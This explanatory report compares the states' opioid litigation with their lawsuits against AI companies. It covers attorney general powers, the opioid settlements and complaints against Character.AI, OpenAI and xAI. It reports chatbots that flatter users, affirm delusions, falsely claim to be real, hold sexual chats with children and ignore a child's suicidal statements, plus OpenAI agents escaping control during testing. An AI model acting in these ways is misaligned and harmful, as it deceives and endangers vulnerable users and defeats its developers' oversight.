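# Connecticut's comparison of AI harms to the opioid crisis, and what it implies for state lawsuits against AI companies

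## What Connecticut's attorney general said, and what state attorneys general can do

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and can investigate and sue companies on behalf of the state and its residents. Attorneys general have sometimes joined forces against a whole industry, as they did against tobacco companies in the 1990s and later against companies that made and sold opioids, a class of addictive painkillers. Both campaigns led to multibillion-dollar settlements. In February 2026 William Tong, a Democrat who has been Connecticut's attorney general since 2019, compared the opioid fight to a newer one over harm from artificial intelligence (AI) and social media. States were by then investigating makers of AI chatbots, programs that hold conversations and in some cases produce images on request, and several states have since sued. Tong's brief remark raised the question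 of whether the opioid lawsuits are a good model for such cases, but he did not answer it.

### The remark of 17 February 2026

Tong was speaking in a joint interview with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), which came out of that interview, is mostly about Bonta and covers Tong only in two sentences at the end. Tong called harm from AI and social media "the consumer protection fight of our time" and said, "This affects all of our children." The article contains no other direct quotes from Tong.

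The reporters paraphrased the opioid comparison, writing that the fight was shaping up to be a bigger battle than the one over opioids. Tong presumably said something close to that, but the article does not give his wording or any argument for the comparison. "Bigger" could refer to the number of people harmed, the wealth of the companies or the length of the litigation. The sentence about children suggests that Tong meant the number of people harmed, though that is a guess.

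This was one official's view, and Reuters attributed no such comparison to Bonta. Tong was also talking about AI and social media together, at a time when the states' cases against social media companies were much further along. Forty-two states had sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, more than two years earlier. The article does not show how far Tong meant the comparison to apply to chatbots alone.

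Bonta's work on AI prompted the interview. He was "beefing up" the California office's expertise through what he called an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". Reuters added that the state's legislature was considering a bill to require such a program. The description fits Senate Bill 69, which would require the attorney general to designate a team for AI-related legal work and report to the legislature every year, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. LegiScan's *CA SB69* (2025) lists the bill as held in committee in August 2025, so Bonta seems to have gone ahead without waiting for it.

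Bonta was also investigating xAI, the Elon Musk company that developed the chatbot Grok. Users had taken ordinary pictures of women and children from the internet and had Grok "undress" them, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). On 16 January Bonta demanded that the company stop creating such images or helping others to create them, and gave it five days to confirm what it was doing in response. xAI said that month that it now rejected requests for sexualised images of real people. In the Reuters interview a month later, Bonta was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, and said that stopping would not excuse what had already happened. On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon also sued several Musk companies over Grok's images, according to Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood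 of sexualized images* (2026). The companies' AI subsidiary replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

### Where the comparison came from

Tong had been comparing technology companies to opioid makers for more than two years, most explicitly in October 2023, when Connecticut joined the suit against Meta. *Connecticut joins lawsuit against Meta for addictive features, harming children's mental health* (Udoma, 2023) quotes him as saying, "Meta has lied to us about the addictive nature of Instagram and Facebook." Tong then drew what he called an analogy with Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, which he accused of lying about the drug's addictive properties. This claim, that a company lied about addiction, is much narrower than the one in the 2026 interview, and it can be tested against the company's documents and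 advertising.

In December 2024 Tong became president-elect of the National Association of Attorneys General, a nonpartisan group through which state attorneys general coordinate. In the WAMC interview *Attorney General Tong says Connecticut is ready for second Trump administration* (2024), he cited the social media and opioid crises as issues Democrats and Republicans were working on together.

A year later, Tong took over as president and said the approaching trials against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube were the successor to the states' fights over tobacco and opioids, because all three involve addiction. "This is the defining fight of our time," he told Swift (2025), in *As Tong takes leadership of attorneys general, states confront tech on AI*. Reuters quoted a similar phrase two months later, but here Tong was referring to litigation over social media addiction. Swift treated chatbots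 separately, reporting that the states were opposing "sycophantic and delusional" products. A sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of truth or safety. That same month, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to AI companies, asking them to meet and to commit to changes by 16 January 2026, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office.

By February, Tong was describing AI as he had described social media in December. He did not, at least in print, repeat his argument about addiction. That omission matters to anyone building on his remark, because a chatbot that affirms a user's delusions may do serious harm even if the user is not addicted to anything.

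Each president of the National Association of Attorneys General picks a priority for the year, and Tong's was the cost of living, so one should not make too much of his position there either. The association's *Connecticut Attorney General William Tong Elected as President* gave the theme as "Driving Down Costs for American Families", with examples such as generic drug prices and energy bills.

The analogy was also in wide use at the time. On 9 February 2026, as two trials against Meta opened, the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, likened them to the cases against "Big Tobacco and Big Pharma" in *Meta Hauled to Court in Two Child Safety Trials* (2026). Eleven days later, the Associated Press used the same idea in the headline of a report by Ortutay (2026), *Big tech's tobacco or opioid moment*. Both pieces were about social media.

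On 5 February, Tong appeared with state senator James Maroney to preview bills on privacy, children's online safety and chatbots. He called the technologies "really powerful" and dangerous for children, and said that state law could better protect adults too, particularly those with mental health needs. CT Mirror's account (2026) contains no mention of opioids. Swift (2026) reported in *Connecticut AG calls out data brokers, chatbots, carmakers as privacy risks* that Tong also warned makers of chatbots that interact with children that month that they might face privacy enforcement. The day after the Reuters interview, he submitted testimony calling social media platforms "addictive by design", which the Connecticut Attorney General's Office published as *Attorney General Tong Submits Testimony Supporting Legislation Combatting Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026).

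A week later, Tong released a memorandum on how existing law applies to AI. *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, 2026) summarises its concerns, which include Grok's images, disinformation, and the use of algorithms to screen tenants and decide on loans. Few of these look much like the opioid crisis, and the announcement does not compare them to it. Tong does not appear to have developed the comparison further, and no other Connecticut official appears to have made it in early 2026. After winning a third term in November, Tong named the social media and video platforms TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat and the gaming company Roblox as next, according to *Tong wins third term as Connecticut attorney general* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026).

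### What an attorney general can do

An attorney general represents the state and the public, not individual victims. People who have suffered a loss can usually bring their own cases, and the two kinds of lawsuit often proceed at the same time. They differ mainly in the means of investigation and the remedies available.

#### Investigation

An inquiry may begin with a letter, such as the one Bonta sent to xAI. Such a letter is only a demand, and a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. A subpoena is stronger because it is a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony, and officials can issue one before filing a lawsuit. Internal documents often decide such cases because they can show what a company knew about a danger while it was telling the public something else.

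Connecticut is slightly unusual in that its main consumer law gives the power to issue subpoenas to the Commissioner of Consumer Protection rather than the attorney general (Connecticut General Assembly, *Chapter 735a Unfair Trade Practices*, 2026). The commissioner can also require a company to produce a written report under oath, even if only to check that it is obeying the law. The attorney general conducts the proceedings in court.

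#### Consumer protection statutes

A consumer protection statute is a state law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Connecticut's is the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA), which dates from 1973. The state can challenge a practice even if the act does not list it, according to the Connecticut Department of Consumer Protection in *The Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA)*. Officials can therefore apply such a law to products nobody had imagined when it passed.

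"Deceptive" and "unfair" are separate grounds. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers, but it can be unfair because of the harm it does, even if the company told no lies. The suits over Grok illustrate both. Oregon accuses the operators of X and Grok of promoting both products as safe when they were not, according to *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026). Virginia also objects to the design itself, alleging that the companies removed safeguards that were standard in the industry and marketed a "spicy mode" for producing nudity.

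#### Penalties and court orders

A civil penalty is money that a court orders a company to pay the state for breaking the law. Under CUTPA it can reach $5,000 for a wilful violation and $25,000 for breaching a restraining order or injunction. These are small sums for a technology company, but they apply per violation, according to the text in Justia's *2023 Connecticut General Statutes* (2023). The total therefore depends on how a court counts violations. If 100,000 residents saw a misleading advertisement, the maximum would be $5,000 if the court counted the advertisement as one wilful violation, and $500 million if it counted one for each resident.

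An injunction is a court order to stop doing something or to do it differently. For a chatbot, it might require age checks or ban certain kinds of conversation with children. Courts can also order a company to return money it took from consumers through an unlawful practice, and CUTPA allows them to revoke a company's licence to do business in the state.

#### Public nuisance

Attorneys general can also sue without relying on a consumer statute. The important claim here is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as public health. It comes largely from court decisions, and traditional examples include blocking a road or polluting a river. The remedy is abatement, which means ending the nuisance or paying to repair its effects, for example by funding treatment.

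A court calculates a civil penalty from the number of violations and the amount the statute allows for each, whereas it bases an abatement award on the cost of remedying the harm. When a harm has spread through a whole population, the abatement award may be far larger. States relied heavily on abatement claims in their suits against opioid companies.

#### Acting together and settling

A multistate action is an investigation, lawsuit or settlement that several attorneys general run together, in one court or in coordinated cases. In the Meta litigation, 33 states filed one federal case and nine more sued in their own courts, which Tong described to CT Mirror as a "thick blanket". States can divide the work, so a small state can take part in litigation it could hardly afford alone. When the federal case against Meta came to trial, lawyers from California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presented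 it for a group of 29 states, with support from the other offices.

Many of these cases end in a settlement, sometimes through a consent judgment, which a court enters as its own order and can enforce. If the company later breaks its promises, the state can go back to that court without having to prove the original wrongdoing. Connecticut also uses a lighter instrument, the assurance of voluntary compliance, in which a company promises to change its conduct and may pay money without admitting a violation. Tong's office entered into five of these under the state's data privacy law in 2025 and collected more than $750,000. Settlements can also compensate victims directly. The state and former students had accused Stone Academy, a defunct nursing school, of unfair and deceptive conduct. The Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Tong Statement Regarding Court Approval of $5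 Million Settlement* (2025) describes the court-approved agreement, under which the students were to receive cash and new training.

### From subpoena to settlement

A state investigation can lead to a lawsuit within months. In August 2026, California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of an incident involving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued less than seven weeks later. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The case has not settled.

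The later stages usually take much longer, as the Meta case shows. The states sued in October 2023. The judge refused to dismiss key parts of the case in 2025 and declined to rule for Meta without a trial in June 2026. Meta then asked two courts to postpone the trial, and both refused (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Tong Issues Statement at Start of Trial Against Meta*, 2026). The states began presenting their evidence on 17 August, in a trial expected to last six to eight weeks. On 26 August, Tong announced a settlement worth up to $17.1 billion that also required changes to Instagram and Facebook (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Tong Announces $17.1 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026).

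## How the states sued the opioid industry

The opioid litigation moved much more slowly than the states' case against Meta. It began in the early 2000s with suits against one company, Purdue Pharma of Stamford, Connecticut. Over the next two decades it spread to the companies that shipped, dispensed and helped advertise prescription opioids. Some of the resulting payments will continue until about 2041.

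### The early cases against Purdue

Purdue launched OxyContin in 1996. The tablet releases the opioid oxycodone slowly, so patients take it every twelve hours. In 2001, West Virginia sued the company over its marketing, and settled in 2004 for $10 million.

In May 2007 Purdue settled with a larger group: Oregon, 25 other states and the District of Columbia. They had accused it of promoting OxyContin for uses that regulators had not approved and of failing to disclose the risks of abuse and diversion (the leakage of a legal drug into illegal use), according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Files Judgment With Purdue Pharma Over Marketing of OxyContin* (2007). Purdue paid the group $19.5 million, an average of about $720,000 per jurisdiction.

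Two days after Oregon filed its judgment, federal prosecutors announced a far larger penalty. The Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliated firm, and three current and former executives pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin and agreed to pay a total of $634.5 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia's *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty to Misbranding* (2007). The company pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug with intent to defraud or mislead.

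The case rested on the difference between what Purdue knew and what it told doctors. Prosecutors said the company knew in 1995 that doctors were worried about addiction and hid this from its sales representatives, according to JURIST's *OxyContin maker pleads guilty to misleading public on drug addictiveness* (2007). Purdue kept describing the drug as less addictive than other painkillers despite warnings from doctors, the media and some of its sales staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm admits deceit about painkiller*. In the *Agreed Statement of Facts* that accompanied the plea, Purdue also admitted training its representatives to present the tablets as hard to misuse by injection, although its own study had found that a user could extract about 68% of the oxycodone from a tablet.

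Tong's 2023 accusation that Meta lied about addiction closely follows this pattern. The 2007 penalties did not end the misconduct. In 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to further federal crimes, for conduct that began in the same month as the first plea.

### Thousands of suits, and one judge in Ohio

Most of the litigation came a decade later. State and local governments began suing in large numbers around 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Opioid Litigation* (2025). The Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Tong Announces $26 Billion Agreement With Opioid Distributors/Manufacturer* (2021) reports that nearly 4,000 of them had filed cases by July 2021.

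Attorneys general investigated together before many of them sued. In September 2017, 41 of them announced that they had demanded documents from the main opioid makers and the three largest distributors, the wholesalers that supply pharmacies. Most states that later sued did so in their own courts. Connecticut sued Purdue in December 2018, a few weeks before Tong took office.

Counties and cities hired private lawyers, and most of their cases ended up in federal court. In December 2017 a panel of federal judges sent these cases to Judge Dan Polster in Cleveland, Ohio, for joint handling before trial. Under this procedure, known as multidistrict litigation, each plaintiff keeps its own lawsuit but shares the work of obtaining documents and questioning witnesses. Polster made clear from the start that he wanted a settlement.

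He also scheduled bellwether trials, early trials of selected cases that show both sides how the rest may go. The first, for two Ohio counties, was set for October 2019. Hours before opening statements, the three distributors and the drug maker Teva settled with the counties for about $260 million. In November 2021 a jury found the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart liable to two other Ohio counties, and Polster later ordered the chains to pay $650 million. All three announced national settlements before the end of 2022. Two years later, Ohio's Supreme Court rejected the legal basis of the $650 million award, but by then the chains had committed to paying far more. The risk of losing many more trials seems to have mattered more to them than their chances on appeal.

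### What the governments alleged

The allegations depended on a company's place in the supply chain. States accused opioid makers of misleading doctors and patients about addiction. New York, for example, accused Purdue and other makers of false and deceptive marketing, according to State AG Report's *All AGs Settle with Purdue Pharma over Opioid-Related Claims*. Tong said Johnson & Johnson, which sold opioids through its subsidiary Janssen, had "callously misled patients and doctors".

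The states investigated whether the distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), had shipped suspicious orders, such as unusually large or frequent ones, that the law required them to refuse. The case against them did not depend on what they had said about the drugs. Governments alleged that pharmacies, the last check before the patient, had filled prescriptions despite warning signs that the drugs would be misused.

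The claims against distributors and pharmacies depended on shipment records. Companies had to report their opioid sales to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration, and in 2018 Polster ordered the agency to give its data to the local governments' lawyers. The portion made public the next year covered about 76 billion pills shipped between 2006 and 2012. The data let lawyers compare the number of pills shipped to a town with its population.

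Internal records also led states to pursue companies that had never handled an opioid. The consulting firm McKinsey advised Purdue in 2013 to "turbocharge" OxyContin sales, partly by directing its sales representatives towards doctors who already prescribed a lot of the drug. The advertising group Publicis worked on Purdue's marketing. Tong called Publicis "a callous mercenary behind some of Purdue Pharma's worst sales and marketing tactics", News 12 Connecticut reported.

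### The settlements

The table lists the main national agreements, with amounts and terms from the Congressional Research Service. Most amounts are maximums, which companies owe in full only if enough governments take part.

| Company | Amount | Payment period | Main conduct terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKesson, Cardinal Health, AmerisourceBergen | Up to $21 billion | 18 years | Share shipment data; detect suspicious orders; stop tying sales staff's pay to revenue from controlled drugs |
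| Johnson & Johnson | Up to $5 billion | No more than 9 years | Stop making, selling and promoting opioids |
| Teva | Up to $4.25 billion, partly in overdose medicine | 13 years | Limit promotion; end sales bonuses based on opioid volume |
| Allergan | Up to $2.02 billion | 7 years | Stop making and selling opioids; limit promotion |
| Walgreens | Up to about $4.95 billion | 15 years | Check prescriptions for warning signs; protect pharmacists who miss sales targets for controlled drugs |
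| CVS | Up to $4.9 billion | 10 years | Same as Walgreens |
| Walmart | Up to about $3.1 billion | 6 years | Same as Walgreens |
| Kroger | Up to $1.4 billion | 11 years | Same as Walgreens |
| McKinsey | Nearly $600 million to states, $207 million to local governments | Complete | Take no more opioid work; publish documents about past work |
| Publicis | $343 million | Complete | Same as McKinsey |

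Published amounts vary slightly depending on what they include. National Opioid Settlement (2024), the official website for the agreements, lists $5.52 billion for Walgreens and $2.74 billion for Walmart, including lawyers' fees and some earlier settlements.

In July 2025 the states announced settlements worth about $720 million with eight more drug makers (Insurance Journal, 2025). A $7.4 billion settlement with Purdue and its owners, the Sackler family, took effect on 1 May 2026, at the end of the company's bankruptcy. In April 2026 the *Global Settlement Tracker* (2026) put the total across all defendants at $58.58 billion, including $774 million from the grocery chain Albertsons that was still awaiting final agreement.

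The conduct terms required less of some companies than of others. Johnson & Johnson had stopped marketing opioids in 2015 and selling them in 2020, according to National Opioid Settlement, so its promise to stay out of the business for ten years mostly prevented a return. The distributors and pharmacies still handle opioids every day and had to change how they handled them.

Those changes may have had a downside. Distributors now set thresholds for each pharmacy, based partly on its past orders, and the Congressional Research Service cites reports that the limits have made some pharmacies hesitant to order or dispense buprenorphine, an opioid that doctors use to treat addiction.

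### How the deals worked

A company facing thousands of plaintiffs gains little from settling with the states if every county can keep suing. The distributors therefore offered more money to states whose local governments gave up their claims. Under the formula in National Opioid Settlement's *Distributors* (2021), 55% of a state's maximum was a base payment, and the other 45% depended on how far the state could deliver what the document calls "near full peace".

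Of every $100 million a state could receive, $55 million was the base payment. The state could earn another $40 million by passing a law that ended existing local claims and barred new ones, or by obtaining releases from every local government that had sued and every sizeable one that had not. It could earn the last $5 million if no new local suit got past its preliminary stage. For the first two years, the distributors paid each state as if it had met all the conditions.

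If local governments covering 90% of the relevant population had joined, the state would have received about $19 million instead of the $40 million. The last holdouts also mattered considerably, because one of the incentives rose from 60% to 95% of its maximum when participation among the localities that had sued went from 98% to 99%.

Attorneys general therefore had a strong reason to press their counties and cities to join, and each locality knew that refusing might cost its neighbours money. These incentives worked, with 46 states confirming their participation by the deadline and 90% of eligible counties and cities giving up their individual suits, according to the counties' national association, NACo (2022). The agreements did not cover claims by Native American tribes, private hospitals, insurers or individuals, so people who had become addicted, and the families of those who died,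 received no compensation through them.

The states also wanted to avoid repeating the 1998 tobacco settlement, which had let them spend the money on anything. Under the main national opioid agreements of 2021 and 2022, governments must spend at least 85% of the money that goes directly to them on addressing the crisis. Eligible uses include naloxone, which can reverse an overdose, and medication for people with an addiction.

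The distributors' deal also created a data clearinghouse. Previously, a pharmacy could spread its orders among several distributors so that none of them saw the total. An independent contractor now combines the three companies' records and shares them with each company and with state regulators. The states and the companies choose equal numbers of members for the panel that oversees this work. If one distributor cuts off a pharmacy over suspected diversion, another that sells the pharmacy only controlled drugs must consider doing the same. A distributor that follows the terms in good faith is presumed to be acting reasonably under the states' existing laws against diversion.

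### Connecticut's share

Connecticut helped lead the states' negotiations with the distributors and Johnson & Johnson. The states divided the money by a formula based on population, overdose deaths, the number of residents with an addiction and the number of opioids prescribed. Connecticut's share was about $300 million over 18 years, with 15% going to its municipalities. The first $11.1 million arrived in July 2022, a year after the announcement, and another $13.5 million followed that October, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Tong Announces Arrival of $13.5 Million to Connecticut*, 2022).

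By mid-2025, Tong said the state had secured $600 million from all defendants. The Purdue settlement added $64 million, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today*, 2026). Before that deal became final, Tong told the Hartford Business Journal that the state had chosen a payment schedule of eight years rather than 18 because waiting for instalments always carries some risk. By then Connecticut had received only about $158 million, and some nonprofit groups were frustrated at how slowly the state was passing the money on.

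An advisory committee recommends how to use the state's portion. By 2025 it had approved 19 recommendations worth just over $110 million, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office. One commitment, of $58.6 million, is to a housing programme described in *Opioid Settlement Cash and Homelessness* (Pattani, 2026). The programme gives people with a verified addiction a rental voucher, a case manager and help with costs such as a security deposit. Jason Fazekas, who had spent years addicted to heroin and living on the street, moved into a flat through the programme in September and by October had been in recovery for nine months. One man's recovery doesn't show how well the programme works, but its eligibility rule does tie the spending to addiction, which rules elsewhere often do more loosely.

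### How governments have spent the money

The best national figures on the spending come from KFF Health News, a health policy news organisation. It compiles public records each year with researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Shatterproof, an addiction charity.

State and local governments received more than $6 billion in opioid settlement money in 2022 and 2023. They spent or committed about a third of it and set aside another third, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *New Database Catalogs More than 7,000 Ways Opioid Settlement Cash is Being Used*. Nobody could trace the rest, because many governments published no reports. Governments spent or committed nearly $2.7 billion in 2024, by KFF Health News's count, and about $3.7 billion in 2025.

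A large part of the 2025 money went to treatment, recovery housing and similar work. But Pattani (2026), in *Alarm raised over local control of opioid cash in Indiana and elsewhere*, also found spending of $150,000 on street lighting in Camden, New Jersey, $130,000 on surveillance cameras in Carmel, Indiana, and $36,200 on a pickleball court in West Virginia. These three examples total less than 0.01% of the year's money and cannot show how common such spending is.

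Reports from individual states suggest that odd uses of settlement money go well beyond a few purchases. In New Jersey, where state and local governments received more than $60 million in a year, money went to concerts, inflatable bounce houses and gym equipment for police officers (DiFilippo, 2026, *Opioid settlement spending shows need for more oversight, NJ advocates warn*). Louisiana gave its sheriffs 20% of its settlement money, and millions of dollars went to police equipment and technology (Pattani, Zuraw and Botic, 2026, *A State Gave Sheriffs 20% of Its Opioid Settlement Cash*).

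Money given to the police can still pay for treatment. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that police departments and jails in Maine received just over 40% of what 29 local governments spent last year. By purpose, the largest share of that spending went to treatment and reducing the harm from drug use. A jail can run a treatment programme, so knowing who received the money is not enough to judge whether it was spent appropriately.

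A government can also use settlement money to pay for something it was already funding and then spend the savings elsewhere. This is hard to detect because the purchase itself may be a suitable use of the money. New Brunswick, New Jersey, reported spending $520,000 on homeless services and described the purpose as "budgetary offsets and allocations". *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation's Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money* (Spears and Pattani, 2026) describes an open dispute over the practice in Washington, DC, while the city was preparing its 2027 budget.

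The settlement agreements suggest how to spend the money more than they dictate it, and it is often unclear who should enforce the limits, as *Leadership Vacuum* (Pattani, 2026) found in New York. Local officials control nearly half the money nationally, and many have no background in addiction policy. Their defenders say these officials know their communities best.

New Mexico's state auditor found in July 2026 that about half of the state's counties and most of its municipalities had spent none of the $110 million they had received from opioid settlements. At the time, the state had the country's largest rise in overdose deaths, according to *NM cities slow to spend $110M in opioid settlement funds* (Boyd, 2026). The auditor attributed the lack of spending partly to a shortage of treatment providers, which money can relieve only slowly.

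These delays add to the decades the litigation took. The distributors' first payments reached the states in 2022, about 26 years after OxyContin went on sale. By then the crisis had moved from prescription pills to heroin and then to illegally made fentanyl, a much stronger opioid. Governments are therefore using money from the makers and sellers of pills largely to deal with a different drug. Arizona has joined 14 national settlements, the longest of which pay out through fiscal year 2041, according to the Arizona Joint Legislative Budget Committee.

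## The case for suing AI companies the same way

Attorneys general who have sued AI companies argue, much as states did against opioid companies, that a business knew its product could hurt people, told the public it was safe and left others to deal with the consequences. No single office has made the whole argument. Its parts appear in complaints from Kentucky, Florida, California and other states, none of them filed by Tong, and some parts fit the opioid litigation much better than others.

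### The argument in the filings

The argument starts with how the companies designed their chatbots. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" so that people would use it more and keep subscribing, according to Shanley's *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, makes a similar claim about Character.AI, where people talk to AI characters, many of them modelled on celebrities or cartoon figures. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the company's description of the characters as "good at pretending to be real". The company displays notices that the characters are not real, but Coleman alleges that the chatbots can undermine these by claiming to be real.

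According to the complaint, more than 20 million people use Character.AI each month and spend over 2 billion minutes chatting. That averages roughly 100 minutes per person, or a little over three minutes a day. The typical user therefore does not appear to use it compulsively, but there could still be a smaller group who chat for hours, and a case about compulsive use would have to be about them.

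This part of the argument matches the opioid complaints only loosely. States mainly accused Purdue of promoting OxyContin aggressively and hiding how addictive it was, whereas this argument concerns the product's design. Florida's Attorney General comes closest to the opioid cases by alleging that ChatGPT causes "behavioral addiction". Texas also alleges that the chatbot is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

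The claim that companies knew about the risks is a closer match. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational AI model that Google decided not to release. Coleman says both men knew Google was worried about safety. In a 2023 interview, Shazeer said large companies had "concerns around launching products that can say anything", and that he wanted to "launch as fast as we can".

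That suggests the founders were willing to take risks, but it is weaker than the evidence against Purdue, whose own study had found that users could extract most of the drug from a tablet. Coleman is also inconsistent about dates. He says the founders left Google and started their company after a controversy over LaMDA in June 2022, but elsewhere he dates the company to 2021. The founders could still have known of Google's concerns before they released the chatbot, which launched in September 2022.

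Coleman may have better evidence than the public can see. His office relied partly on documents that the company handed over and marked confidential, and it blacked out the passages that draw on them in the public version. Those passages seem to include examples of harmful chats and complaints from users.

California's case against OpenAI, which concerns AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), relies more heavily on the company's own disclosures. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He also says the company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But he accuses OpenAI of having "ignored or missed" signs of trouble before the most serious incident. That wording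 leaves open whether OpenAI ignored the signs, which would make the case look like Purdue's, or missed them, which would look more like carelessness.

Public assurances of safety are the closest parallel between the opioid and AI cases. Purdue told doctors that OxyContin was less addictive than other painkillers. Character.AI's website said its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others", and Shazeer predicted in January 2023 that it would be "super helpful" to people who were lonely or depressed. Some of these statements are closer to hopes than to facts, and a company will use that as a defense. Claims about testing are easier to check. Several states allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, and internal records should show what tests the company ran.

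The states emphasise children and people in distress. Coleman cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, in which 72% of teenagers said they had used AI companions and 12% said they had used them for emotional or mental health support. He also describes lawsuits by the families of a 14-year-old boy and a 13-year-old girl who died by suicide after long relationships with Character.AI chatbots. According to a television investigation he cites, the girl mentioned her intention 55 times and the app never alerted her parents or sought help. These accounts come from the families and journalists, and Coleman's office did not establish them itself.

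The states' position against AI companies is stronger in one respect than it was against opioid makers. A prescription opioid normally reached a patient through a doctor and a pharmacist, either of whom could have refused. A chatbot talks to a child directly, often without a parent knowing, so the company has fewer people to share the blame with.

The filings are weakest on cost. Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments, and Florida wants damages on behalf of its residents. Opioid plaintiffs could ask for money to meet a specific need, such as addiction treatment, but Kentucky does not ask Character.AI to pay for anyone's treatment.

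In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats. Coleman argues that a lawsuit is still needed because a child can get around this with a false date of birth and the company could reverse its voluntary changes at any time. An injunction or consent judgment would prevent it from reversing them. This is probably the best practical reason to sue a company that is already making changes, and it applies whether or not chatbots resemble opioids.

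### From letters to subpoenas

Attorneys general wrote letters about AI for more than two years before most of the lawsuits. In September 2023, 54 of them warned the US Senate of "a race against time" to protect children from AI. In August 2025, 44 wrote to companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children. That letter followed the disclosure of internal Meta documents that permitted its chatbots to flirt and act out romances with children as young as eight, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). Such documents are valuable in court because they can show that a company chose to allow the behavior, which is harder to excuse than a malfunction.

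The bipartisan letter of December 2025 widened the complaint to "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. It demanded better quality control and stressed the danger to vulnerable people who may not recognise it, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January, before the letter's deadline for commitments. Later that month, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI about Grok's sexual images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

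In his memorandum of 25 February, Tong took the legal position that existing law already covers AI. The case for suing AI companies the same way depends on that position. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, later made the same point about Florida's lawsuit in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, writing, "No law has an AI exemption."

In June 2026, 42 states began jointly demanding evidence from OpenAI in an investigation led by New York and California. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, issued a subpoena for documents on advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, its handling of health data, its dealings with children and older people, and the internal policies that govern its models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. These requests closely follow the argument, since engagement records would bear on design, advertising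 records on public assurances, and internal policies on what the company knew.

Attorneys general also demanded documents from opioid companies before many of their states sued. This time some states did not wait, including Florida, which sued OpenAI at the start of June, before the subpoena went out.

In August, Iowa and 14 other states wrote to OpenAI after a security incident involving its experimental models. They told the company to halt the tests responsible until it showed it could run them safely, according to the Iowa Attorney General. By the end of October, eight of those 15 states had sued OpenAI. The table lists the main lawsuits by attorneys general against AI companies.

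| State | Date in 2026 | Defendants | Main claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 8 January | Character Technologies and its two founders | Deception and unfairness; misuse of children's data; unjust enrichment |
| Florida | 1 June | OpenAI companies and Sam Altman | Deception; negligence; strict liability; fraud; public nuisance |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | 14 October | OpenAI | Violations of consumer protection statutes |
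| Texas | October | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Violations of consumer protection statutes |
| California | November | OpenAI's foundation and its operating group | Unfair business practices; public nuisance |
| Virginia, Oregon | 23 November | Several Elon Musk companies | Deception about the safety of X and Grok (Oregon); unsafe design (Virginia) |

### Kentucky's five claims against Character.AI

Coleman sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with Shazeer and De Freitas personally. The company has since entered bankruptcy. Only the first of the complaint's five claims closely resembles the opioid cases.

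That claim relies on Kentucky's consumer protection statute. Coleman accuses the company of presenting Character.AI as safe, suitable for young people and responsibly moderated when it knew of widespread harmful conversations. He also says it never told Kentuckians, among other things, that its chatbots would claim to be real, encourage eating disorders and self-harm, and hold sexually explicit conversations. In 2007, Oregon and its partners similarly accused Purdue of failing to disclose OxyContin's risks.

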